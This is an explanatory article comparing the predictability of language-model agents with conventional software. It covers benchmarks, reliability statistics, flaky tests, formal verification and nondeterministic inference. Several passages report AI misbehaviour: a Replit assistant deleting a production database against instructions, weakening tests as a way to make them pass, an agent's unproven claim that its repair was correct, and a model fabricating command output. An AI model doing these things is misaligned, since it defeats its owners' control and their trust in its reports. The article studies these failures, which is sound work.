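# How predictable are the abilities of language model agents compared with conventional software?

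## What is a language model agent, and what can one try to predict about it?

A language model agent, or agent for short, is a large language model that runs in a loop with software tools and chooses its own next action until it stops. The model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The tools carry out the actions it chooses, such as searching files, changing a line of code, looking up a customer's order or opening a web page. Companies now sell agents that repair software, answer customers and do research online.

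People can predict much of what most software will do by reading its code, because a programmer wrote down what should happen in each case. Nobody wrote such instructions for the model inside an agent. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted, and even its developers learn what it can do mostly by running it. How well one can predict an agent depends a good deal on what one is trying to predict.

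### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that holds the prompts, tools, memory and limits. Many engineers call this code a harness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

The scaffold can be very small. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, uses about 100 lines of Python for a loop, a single tool (the command line), a list of past messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its reported benchmark results are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose because the figures come from the developers themselves and involve different models and dates. If it is roughly right, most of what an agent can do comes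 from the model, which one cannot read like a program.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With *z* for a token's score, the probability of token *i* is

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T),

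where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top candidates, as *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) explains. Suppose that only three tokens are possible and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the first rises to 87%.

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. It can instead take the most probable token every time, which is the simplest method that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes. The probability of a stretch of text is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. An early draw therefore changes the probabilities of all later tokens, which is one reason the same agent can succeed at a task once and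 fail the next time.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns a model's text into actions. The scaffold joins its instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request into one prompt, and the model generates a response. If the response contains a tool call, such as a command to list files, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls, and the scaffold has to condense the prompt when it nears the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once.

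### An agent fixing a bug

*SWE-rebench* (2025), a collection of repair tasks for coding agents, includes the log of one such run. GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in 2025, worked on scikit-rf, a Python library for radio-frequency engineering. A user had noticed a bug in a plotting function that computes (1 + y) / (1 − y), which fails when y is exactly 1. Two lines just before the formula were meant to shift such values by a trillionth, but they checked x instead of y.

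The agent first searched the repository for the function's name, and the tool returned a file and a line number, 4830. It opened the file there, compared the code with the user's report and replaced the two lines. To find tests, it listed the top directory, which had none, then the package directory, which had a folder of tests, and then that folder. It ran everything in the folder. After these seven commands, it wrote a closing message that the solution was correct and safe to submit. The model generated that message in the same way as everything else it wrote in the log, so the message doesn't prove that the repair works.

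No programmer specified this sequence of steps. The agent ran a second directory listing because the first showed no tests. Its instructions also recommended writing a short script to reproduce any reported error, but it never wrote one. In its closing message, it explained that reading the code was enough because the fault was a logic error and not a crash. That may well be sensible, but it shows that an instruction in a prompt only makes a behaviour more likely, whereas a line of code makes the computer do it.

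The scaffold alone doesn't determine what an agent can do either. *SWE-rebench* ran other models with the same scaffold and the same general instructions. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, repeatedly made up the computer's replies to its commands and got stuck in a loop of formatting errors.

### Programs with written rules

A conventional program could make the same repair. A programmer would write a one-line script that replaces the faulty expression with the right one. The script wouldn't fix a different bug, but anyone who reads it can tell that, in any file, it will change that expression wherever it occurs and leave the rest alone.

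Programs that handle language used to work this way too. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966, played a psychotherapist by substituting words according to simple rules. In the conversation that van Duijn and colleagues reprint, ELIZA answers a remark about "my boyfriend" with a question about "your boyfriend". Anyone who has the list of rules can find the one that produced this reply, but no such list exists for a modern model's replies.

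In some systems, a programmer fixes the path that the model follows. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls these workflows, because they follow "predefined code paths", and keeps the word agent for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are predictable and consistent, and agents for open-ended problems in which one cannot foresee the number of steps. Systems with a fixed path could still perform well on early benchmarks. Barbaste and colleagues note that Agentless, which always locates the fault, repairs it and then checks the repair, was competitive with agent loops on a smaller set of bug-fixing tasks. One knows the order of the steps in such a system in advance, but not what the model will write at each step.

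### Ability, reliability and tendency

An agent's ability is what it can do under some workable set-up, even if it does not succeed every time. A low score therefore does not prove that the agent lacks an ability. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder does well on several tests of plain code writing, and *SWE-rebench* attributes its difficulties as an agent to poor instruction-following. It might have done better with a scaffold that had a more forgiving command format. Researchers call getting a model to show its full ability elicitation, and until someone has done this, a failure is hard to interpret.

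Reliability is how consistently an agent does what it can do. Suppose two agents each solve an average of 50 tasks out of 100. The first solves the same 50 every time, while the second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Only the first agent's owner can learn which tasks to give it. For this reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure reliability separately from the success rate in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They argue that a very able system can be unreliable, and that a less able one can be highly reliable within its limits.

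An agent's tendency to act in a certain way is also distinct from its ability to do so. The agent that worked on scikit-rf was told not to modify the existing tests under any circumstances. Its editing tool could have changed them, and weakening a test is one way to make it pass, but in this run the agent left them alone. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues recount that a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Owners can expect an agent with access to a database to be able to delete it, but they also need to know how often it will.

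Rabanser and colleagues count violations of such constraints separately from success at the task. They also leave this count out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

### Five predictions

Different people need to predict different things about agents. The examples in the table are for a coding agent.

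| What one predicts | Example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The average score of a model not yet trained | What share of a set of bug-fixing tasks will the next model solve? | The developer, who must decide whether a training run is worth its cost and which safeguards to have ready |
| The date at which agents reach a level | When will agents complete, half of the time, tasks that take a skilled person a week? | The regulator, whose rules may take years to come into force |
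| Which tasks a given agent can do | Can this agent handle our old billing system? | The buyer, who has to choose what to hand over |
| Whether a particular run will succeed | Is the repair that it has just delivered right? | The buyer's staff, who either accept the work or spend time checking it |
| How often a rare unwanted action occurs | In how many of a million runs will it delete data without permission? | The regulator, and the developer before a release |

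Getting one of these predictions right is not enough to make the next. If a developer correctly forecasts that its new model will solve 70% of a benchmark, a buyer still does not know whether it can do her kind of task. Even if she learns that the agent succeeds at that kind of task nine times in ten, she still does not know whether today's run will succeed.

An agent's average score should be easier to predict than the result of a single run, because luck on separate tasks partly cancels out. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of 500 independent tasks, its score will typically differ from 70% by about 2 percentage points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), whereas any single run either succeeds or fails. This calculation assumes the agent already exists. A forecast for an untrained model has to extrapolate from smaller or older models, and it can miss an emergent ability,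 which is one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones.

The last row of the table differs from the others because the rates that matter there can be extremely small. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the American aviation regulator works with a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A benchmark of a few hundred tasks cannot confirm a rate anywhere near that low.

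### Three recurring benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Three of them come up again and again in research on agents.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, typically real bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People checked the tasks before including them. The agent receives the report and the code, and must change the code so that the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, estimate that a full run uses hundreds of millions of tokens, so a developer who changes an agent every week has good reason to want to predict the result instead of measuring it.

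In tau-bench (τ-bench), the agent does customer service for a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while it uses tools that read and change a database. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends in the state the task's author specified.

GAIA consists of 466 questions for a general assistant, at three levels of difficulty. The questions require web searches, reading attached files and several steps of reasoning, but each has one short correct answer, such as a name or a number, so a program can check responses against it.

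### How to score a prediction

For forecasts of a number, such as an average score, the usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose someone forecasts scores of 60% and 70% for two agents, which then score 61% and 63%. The errors are 1 and 7 points, the average of their squares is 25, and the root-mean-square error is 5 points. This is higher than the plain average of the two errors, 4 points, because squaring gives the larger error more weight.

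A prediction about a single run is usually stated as a confidence that the agent will succeed. One way to judge such predictions is by their calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If an agent reports 80% confidence on each of 50 tasks and completes 40 of them, it is well calibrated at that level. If it completes 30, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

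AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. If two successes have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures have 0.7 and 0.3, the success has the higher confidence in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and ranking every success above every failure gives 1.

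A perfect score on calibration or AUROC doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 (a tie counts as half), and its user can't tell from the reports which fifth of the work to check. Another agent might report 99% on all its successes and 98% on all its failures. Its AUROC is 1, but it is badly calibrated, and a user who took the 98% at face value would accept every failure.

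## How predictable is conventional software?

Conventional software is much more predictable than an agent, but it isn't completely predictable. Programmers can often tell exactly what a program will do with a given input, and they have proved what a few programs will do with every input. But nearly all software has bugs, some tests give different results on unchanged code, and no practical amount of testing can show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

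### Specifications, repeatable runs and readable code

A specification is a statement of what a program must do for each allowed input. For a function that picks the larger of two whole numbers, the complete specification is that the result must equal one of the inputs and be no smaller than the other. Given 3 and 7, the only correct result is 7, so a tester can check that the function returns 7 for these inputs. Whatever is used to decide whether an output is correct, here the comparison with 7, is called the test oracle.

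A single test like this is informative because the function will give the same result tomorrow. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional programs as typically repeatable when the input and environment stay the same. If a test fails, a programmer can run it again, stop the program partway through and look for the step that went wrong.

Programmers also build large programs out of small functions, which they can read and test separately. Someone who reads "if a is greater than b, return a; otherwise return b" can see that the function returns the larger of any two numbers, including pairs that nobody has tested.

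Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software doesn't wear out as hardware does. Its faults are there from the start, and failures seem random only because the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. In the simplest case, one could in principle list the inputs on which a program fails, and the list would stay the same until someone changed the code. One couldn't make such a list for an agent that succeeds at a task once and fails at it the next time.

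### What a machine-checked proof covers

For a few programs, people have written a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification for every input, and a computer has checked each step. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what other programs can access. In 2009, a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. The proof assumed that the compiler translates the C code correctly, that the hardware works as documented, and that a few hundred lines of lower-level code are correct. Later work removed the compiler assumption for some processors.

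CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that whenever it compiles a program successfully, the resulting assembly code behaves in a way that the original program permits. The proof assumes that its formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions are accurate. It doesn't show that the original program is correct, and CompCert will faithfully translate a programmer's mistake.

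In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) raise two objections to relying on proofs. A proof can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings rather than to the product itself. They expected proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but thought no such problems existed yet. The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler have arguably changed that, and checking proofs by computer has greatly reduced the risk of errors in them. The second objection remains because nobody can prove that a specification captures what users need.

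### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a tool that could settle such questions for every program. For any property of what programs output that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

This follows from an older result, Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose someone had a checker that could tell whether any program ever outputs a command to delete a file. To find out whether some program P finishes, they could write a new program that runs P, discards its output and then outputs a deletion command. The new program outputs that command only if P finishes, so the checker would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable, and therefore it can't exist.

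The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove that a particular program never deletes a file. Practical code analysis tools get around this limit by sometimes giving no answer, raising false alarms or accepting only restricted programs.

Rice's theorem doesn't explain why agents are harder to predict than other software. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token and can read only a limited amount of text. If the agent also has a limit on its steps, testing every input and every sequence of tokens the model could sample would, in principle, show whether the agent can ever output a certain command. In practice, there are far too many combinations to test.

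### What tests miss

Even simple programs can have too many inputs to test them all. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^38. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10^22 years to finish.

In other kinds of engineering, one can often infer untested results from tested ones. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this doesn't work for software, because neighbouring inputs can produce completely different outputs. In the scikit-rf bug, for example, the formula (1 + y) / (1 − y) works when y is 0.999 but fails when y is exactly 1, so a thousand tests with random values of y would almost certainly miss the fault. Someone reading the code would notice the division by 1 − y and know to test y = 1.

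Programmers first find the faults that cause failures most often, and each further improvement in reliability takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

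### Flaky tests

A flaky test both passes and fails on the same code. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, by Luo, Hariri and colleagues, was the first extensive study of such tests. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) lists common causes, including parts of a program that run at the same time, unreliable third-party code and problems with the machines that run the tests.

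Micco's slides, *The State of Continuous Integration Testing @Google*, report that Google used 2–16% of its computing resources to re-run flaky tests. People often misquote this figure as the share of test failures that are flaky. For that share, Ziftci and Cavalcanti, also at Google, cite 4.56% from Luo and colleagues. Several other percentages are in circulation, each a share of something different.

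| Share of what? | Flaky share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | About 1.5% | Micco |
| Tests with any flakiness | Almost 16% | Micco |
| Changes from passing to failing | About 84% | Micco |
| All test failures | 4.56% | Ziftci and Cavalcanti |
| Computing resources for tests | 2–16% | Micco |

The 84% and the 4.56% can both be right. When a programmer really breaks something, the test keeps failing until someone repairs the code. All these failures count towards the total number of failures, but only the first is a change from passing to failing.

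Flaky tests can pass or fail on the same code. Micco estimates that about 15 of the 1,000 or so tests in an average Google project will fail because of flakiness when a team wants to release it. He also reports that engineers introduce new flakiness about as fast as they remove it. Still, around 98.5% of test runs are not flaky, and engineers treat the rest as defects with causes they can look for, whereas an agent's results vary even when nothing is broken.

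### Failure rates too low to test

One can estimate how often a program fails without knowing which inputs cause the failures. Suppose that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure, and that the chance of failure in each trial is *p*. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, one sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

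The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the program fails at most about once in 1,000 runs. A clean record of 1,000 runs is not enough, because a program that fails once in 1,000 runs on average still has a 37% chance of completing that many without a failure.

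For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli get a similar result for a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

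Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence a clean record should give someone who starts out knowing nothing about the program. If it has run for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of lasting a billion. Being more confident requires strong evidence beyond the test, such as the record of similar products. The researchers doubt such evidence is usually strong enough, partly because nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

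Butler and Finelli also examine a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the majority decides the output. If the versions failed independently, each once in a million runs, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written by teams that never talk to each other will tend to fail on the same ones.

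Testing can still readily measure ordinary software failure rates. Butler and Finelli calculate that even their extreme target would take only 1.3 years to check for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

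Some conventional software is very reliable. According to Littlewood and Strigini, telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence came from many copies in use, so the buyers of the first switches didn't have it. Littlewood and Strigini also note that the one-in-a-billion requirement for aircraft excludes software faults, which they consider unreasonable when everything else has to meet a number. The aviation requirement is therefore a poor example of a standard that conventional software has demonstrably met and agents have not. Tests before release can't show that either meets it.

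### Which assumptions fail for agents

The clearest difference between agents and other software is that agents lack a complete specification. A complete specification for a coding agent would have to define the right repair for every possible bug report. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues observe in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* that developers often begin with only a vague idea of what to test, and that passing every test is often neither feasible nor the aim. Many conventional programs have incomplete specifications too, but their programmers still had to choose a definite response to each case the code handles.

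The same request to an agent can also have several acceptable responses, which is why *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued". The scikit-rf bug, for example, could be repaired by shifting the value slightly or by handling y = 1 as a separate case. A tester who compared the agent's code with one model answer would reject good repairs. SWE-bench Verified avoids this by testing what the repaired code does, but that only works if someone has written suitable tests. It is much harder to define a pass for a research report or a conversation with an angry customer.

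Ma and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt can noticeably change a model's output. Conventional software can be just as sensitive to its input, as the plotting function was, but a programmer can look for the sensitive points in the code and test on both sides of them. Nobody can find the wording at which a model's answer will change by looking through its parameters.

Testers of conventional software often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run, since a line that never ran could contain an undetected fault. Huo and colleagues consider such measures inadequate for agents. A model learns its behaviour from data and performs much the same sequence of calculations for every prompt, so a handful of prompts could run almost all of its code without revealing much about how it will respond to others. The effects of repairs are also harder to limit. A programmer who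 corrects one function can usually work out which other parts of the program depend on it, although the correction may still introduce a new fault. When a developer retrains a model to correct one behaviour, no comparable boundaries limit what else changes.

Agents don't satisfy the assumption of repeatable execution either. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but Dobslaw and colleagues report that repeated queries can still produce inconsistent outputs, partly for numerical reasons. The rule of three still applies, because it requires only a stable failure rate, not identical results. Someone could run an agent 3,000 times on randomly chosen tasks and draw the same conclusion as for any other program.

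But the conclusion would hold only for similar tasks, and only if the tester recognised every failure. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about conventional programs, whose reliability can differ greatly between users. The problem is worse for agents because people use them for such varied work and their set-up changes often. Dobslaw and colleagues found that switching the model or temperature setting could dramatically change how an agent-based system behaved. After such a change, the 3,000 clean runs are evidence only about the old set-up.

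### Which ordinary tests still apply

Agents still contain a lot of conventional software. Ma and colleagues divide applications that use language models into three layers and examine which existing tests work in each.

| Layer | What it contains | Which tests apply |
|---|---|---|
| System shell | Connections to other services, code that runs the tools, retries and time limits | Ordinary tests of single functions, of their combinations and of performance |
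| Prompt orchestration | Code that assembles prompts, keeps track of progress and condenses earlier text | Ordinary tests of the logic, plus checks on the meaning of the text |
| Inference core | The model's parameters, the method for choosing tokens and built-in safety mechanisms | Statistical evaluation of the outputs |

The shell and the orchestration code together make up the scaffold. To test it, a programmer can replace the model with a few lines of code that always return the same tool call, which makes the test as repeatable as any other. The test checks whether the scaffold runs the right command, adds the output to the prompt and stops at its step limit.

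Programmers can also use the scaffold to enforce rules. For example, they can make an editing tool block changes to any file in the test folder, and use ordinary tests to confirm that it does. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, this restriction will hold whatever the model writes. However, it applies only to that tool. An agent with access to the command line could change the same files in many other ways, and the programmer would have to block those too.

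Testing each layer separately can miss faults that pass between them. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a formatting error in the shell produces a faulty prompt, which leads the model to an abnormal output. In an agent, that output may become the next command, and a scaffold that passes all its tests will still carry it out, even if it is wrong. Huo and colleagues note that agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve a software issue, and that an early mistake may become visible only at the end.

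## Why does the same agent succeed at a task once and fail the next time?

Two runs of the same agent can differ because the software draws tokens at random, because the server rounds its calculations differently when it is busy, or because something outside the model has changed. Each new token depends on those the agent has already written, so even a small early difference can change the result.

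### Random draws and temperature

Suppose that at every step one token has a probability of 99% and one alternative has 1%. Two runs then pick the same token at a given step 98% of the time, but they stay identical for 100 tokens only about 14% of the time, and a coding agent writes thousands of tokens.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how soon repeated runs diverge. They ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each set-up, and compared the runs token by token. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding agents, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token at its usual temperature of 1. Even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, half had diverged by token 56.

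Setting the temperature to 0 can also make an agent worse. In the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0. Devstral 2, a larger model from the French company Mistral, did about equally well at both settings. Users of some leading models can no longer set the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists the sampling settings as removed from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

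### How one token changes a run

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, worked on Django, a Python library for building websites. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, which splits a long list into pages. Both runs used a temperature of 0 and began with the same 93 tokens. Then the model wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other.

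In the first run, the agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and saw more of the surrounding code. The scaffold adds each command's output to the prompt, so from then on the agent had different information in each run. It inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the file in the first run, but found the right place and solved the task in the second.

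This pair of runs doesn't prove that the word "search" caused the first run to fail. Testing that would require restarting the agent many times from just after that word and counting the failures. Runs also often diverge early and still reach the same result.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate business software, reports that scores varied most on complex tasks spanning several applications and least on simple operations in a single application. On an expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model and Claude Opus both reached 0.80 in their best run, but the Qwen model didn't repeat that score. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, scored 0.10 in all three of its runs, so an agent can be consistent and still fail every time. Three runs are too few to measure how much a score varies, but they do show that an agent's best score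 can be misleading.

### Rounding that depends on other users

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model's token scores come from very long sums, and a different order changes their last digits.

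The order of the additions changes because servers process requests from many users together in batches. The graphics processors' code splits its sums differently for large and small batches, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is. This usually makes no difference because one token scores well above the others, but when two are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks first.

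Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) made this explanation widely known. He pointed out that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives identical results, even though the processor's many parallel parts may finish in any order. Engineers had often blamed that varying order for the differences in answers. A server that received the same set of requests would also return the same answers, but users can't control what others send.

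To see how much this matters, the company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

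The company then replaced the code for the affected calculations with "batch-invariant" code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software produced 1,000 short responses in 26 seconds. The first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software.

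Rounding can also change whether an answer is right, unlike in the birthplace example, where both answers are correct. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change in server load alone altered a model's answers to 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) in the GSM8K benchmark. Each of those problems takes a single response, whereas an agent may need dozens of responses to finish one task.

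### Which systems offer repeatable output

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a batch-invariant mode. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, tested its mode in groups of 50 trials (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). One group produced 18 distinct outputs in the normal mode, while every group produced only one in the batch-invariant mode, which was about 34% slower on average. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, users can also fix the seed, the number from which the software computes its "random" draws, so that runs repeat even at temperatures above 0. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the program's mode as a beta version and lists the models on which the developers have checked it.

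Neither mode works in every case. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations, combining each mode with two versions of the code for one central calculation. They varied the batch, the way the server divided up the prompt and its reuse of earlier calculations, and checked whether the token scores stayed identical to the last bit. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the scores always matched in three of the four configurations, but with Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches. These results show the limits of the two modes more than they show bugs, because Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of checked models and a mismatch in the last digits often leaves the chosen token unchanged.

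The slowdown also depends heavily on the set-up. On two larger models, each spread over four processors, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's repeatable mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that was generating 845 tokens per second for ten users. When an eleventh user asked for repeatable output, the server used the slower calculations for the whole batch, and the total fell to about 415 tokens per second. These slowdowns may be why operators mostly keep such modes for debugging.

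The slowdown from making output repeatable seems to be shrinking. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, and *CoRun* (2026), which uses a different method, reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant inference. These figures come from the systems' developers, but they suggest that engineers can largely solve the problem of making a model's output repeatable.

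Companies that run an open model on their own machines benefit most from this. Customers who use a provider's servers depend on what the provider offers. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" for its seed setting, and Microsoft warns Azure customers that responses can still vary with the same seed.

### Changes in tools, models and prompts

Even a repeatable model will behave differently when it receives different text. An agent has to search the web to answer a GAIA question, and between runs the search results may be reordered, a page may change or a download may time out. Any of these changes the prompt for the next step. In tau-bench, the model that plays the customer words the same complaint differently each time. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, treats this variation as useful because a customer service agent has to handle different wordings of the same request.

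Providers also change models without changing their names. OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" four times between June and November 2026. It advises companies to build products on its numbered models instead, but those can change too. In September, it fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. In October, it changed the default way its hosted agents condense earlier text.

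OpenAI announced all of these changes, but a customer who missed the announcements would only have seen the same agent start to behave differently. OpenAI also says it may change the numerical set-up of its servers a few times a year. It includes a code, the system fingerprint, in its responses to some requests so that customers can notice when the set-up has changed.

The user's wording also matters. Bjarnason and colleagues cite experiments in which changes to spacing, punctuation, capital letters or the order of examples substantially affected models' performance, even though the meaning stayed the same. Two employees will rarely request the same repair in the same words, so a company may see one agent both succeed and fail at what it considers the same task.

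### Why repeatable output can still be unpredictable

A hash function is a short conventional program that turns any text into a string of digits. It always gives the same output for the same text, but changing one letter changes the output completely, and nobody can tell what the new output will be without running the program. An agent with repeatable inference is similar. Its owner knows what it will do with a prompt it has already run in the same environment, but may know little about what it will do with a new prompt.

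The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because similar prompts often lead an agent to similar behaviour. But the owner learns this from experience with many prompts, not from the fact that inference is repeatable.

Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition of deterministic inference and still produce the wrong tokens. Suppose an agent solves a task with 70% of all possible seeds. If its owner fixes one seed, the agent will either always solve that task or always fail it, and the owner has to run it to find out which. Fixing the seed doesn't change the agent's chance of solving a new task. It does let a programmer replay a failed run exactly, as with ordinary software.

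### Pass@k and pass^k

Researchers measure success over repeated runs in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds. Pass^k, which tau-bench introduced, is the chance that all *k* succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks in a benchmark, and both equal the ordinary success rate when *k* is 1.

Two agents can have the same 90% success rate but differ in consistency. If the first always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 (the share of tasks solved in all eight attempts) and its pass@8 (the share solved in at least one of eight) are both 90%. If the second has a 90% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%, and its pass@8 is 1 − 0.1^8, or almost exactly 100%.

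The relevant measure depends on whether someone can recognise a success. If a piece of code has good tests, a programmer can run the agent eight times and keep a version that passes, so pass@8 is the right figure. A shop can't let its agent handle a refund eight times and keep the best attempt. Many customers make the same kind of request, and each needs the first attempt to work.

To estimate these chances, researchers run the agent *n* times on each task and count its successes, *c*. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimates for one task are

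pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Ten runs of an agent form 45 possible pairs. If 7 of the runs succeed, both runs succeed in 21 pairs and both fail in 3. Pass^2, the chance that both runs in a pair succeed, is therefore 21/45, or 47%, and pass@2, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 42/45, or 93%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas assume interchangeable runs. The formulas don't apply if an agent's first attempt changes a database that the second one uses.

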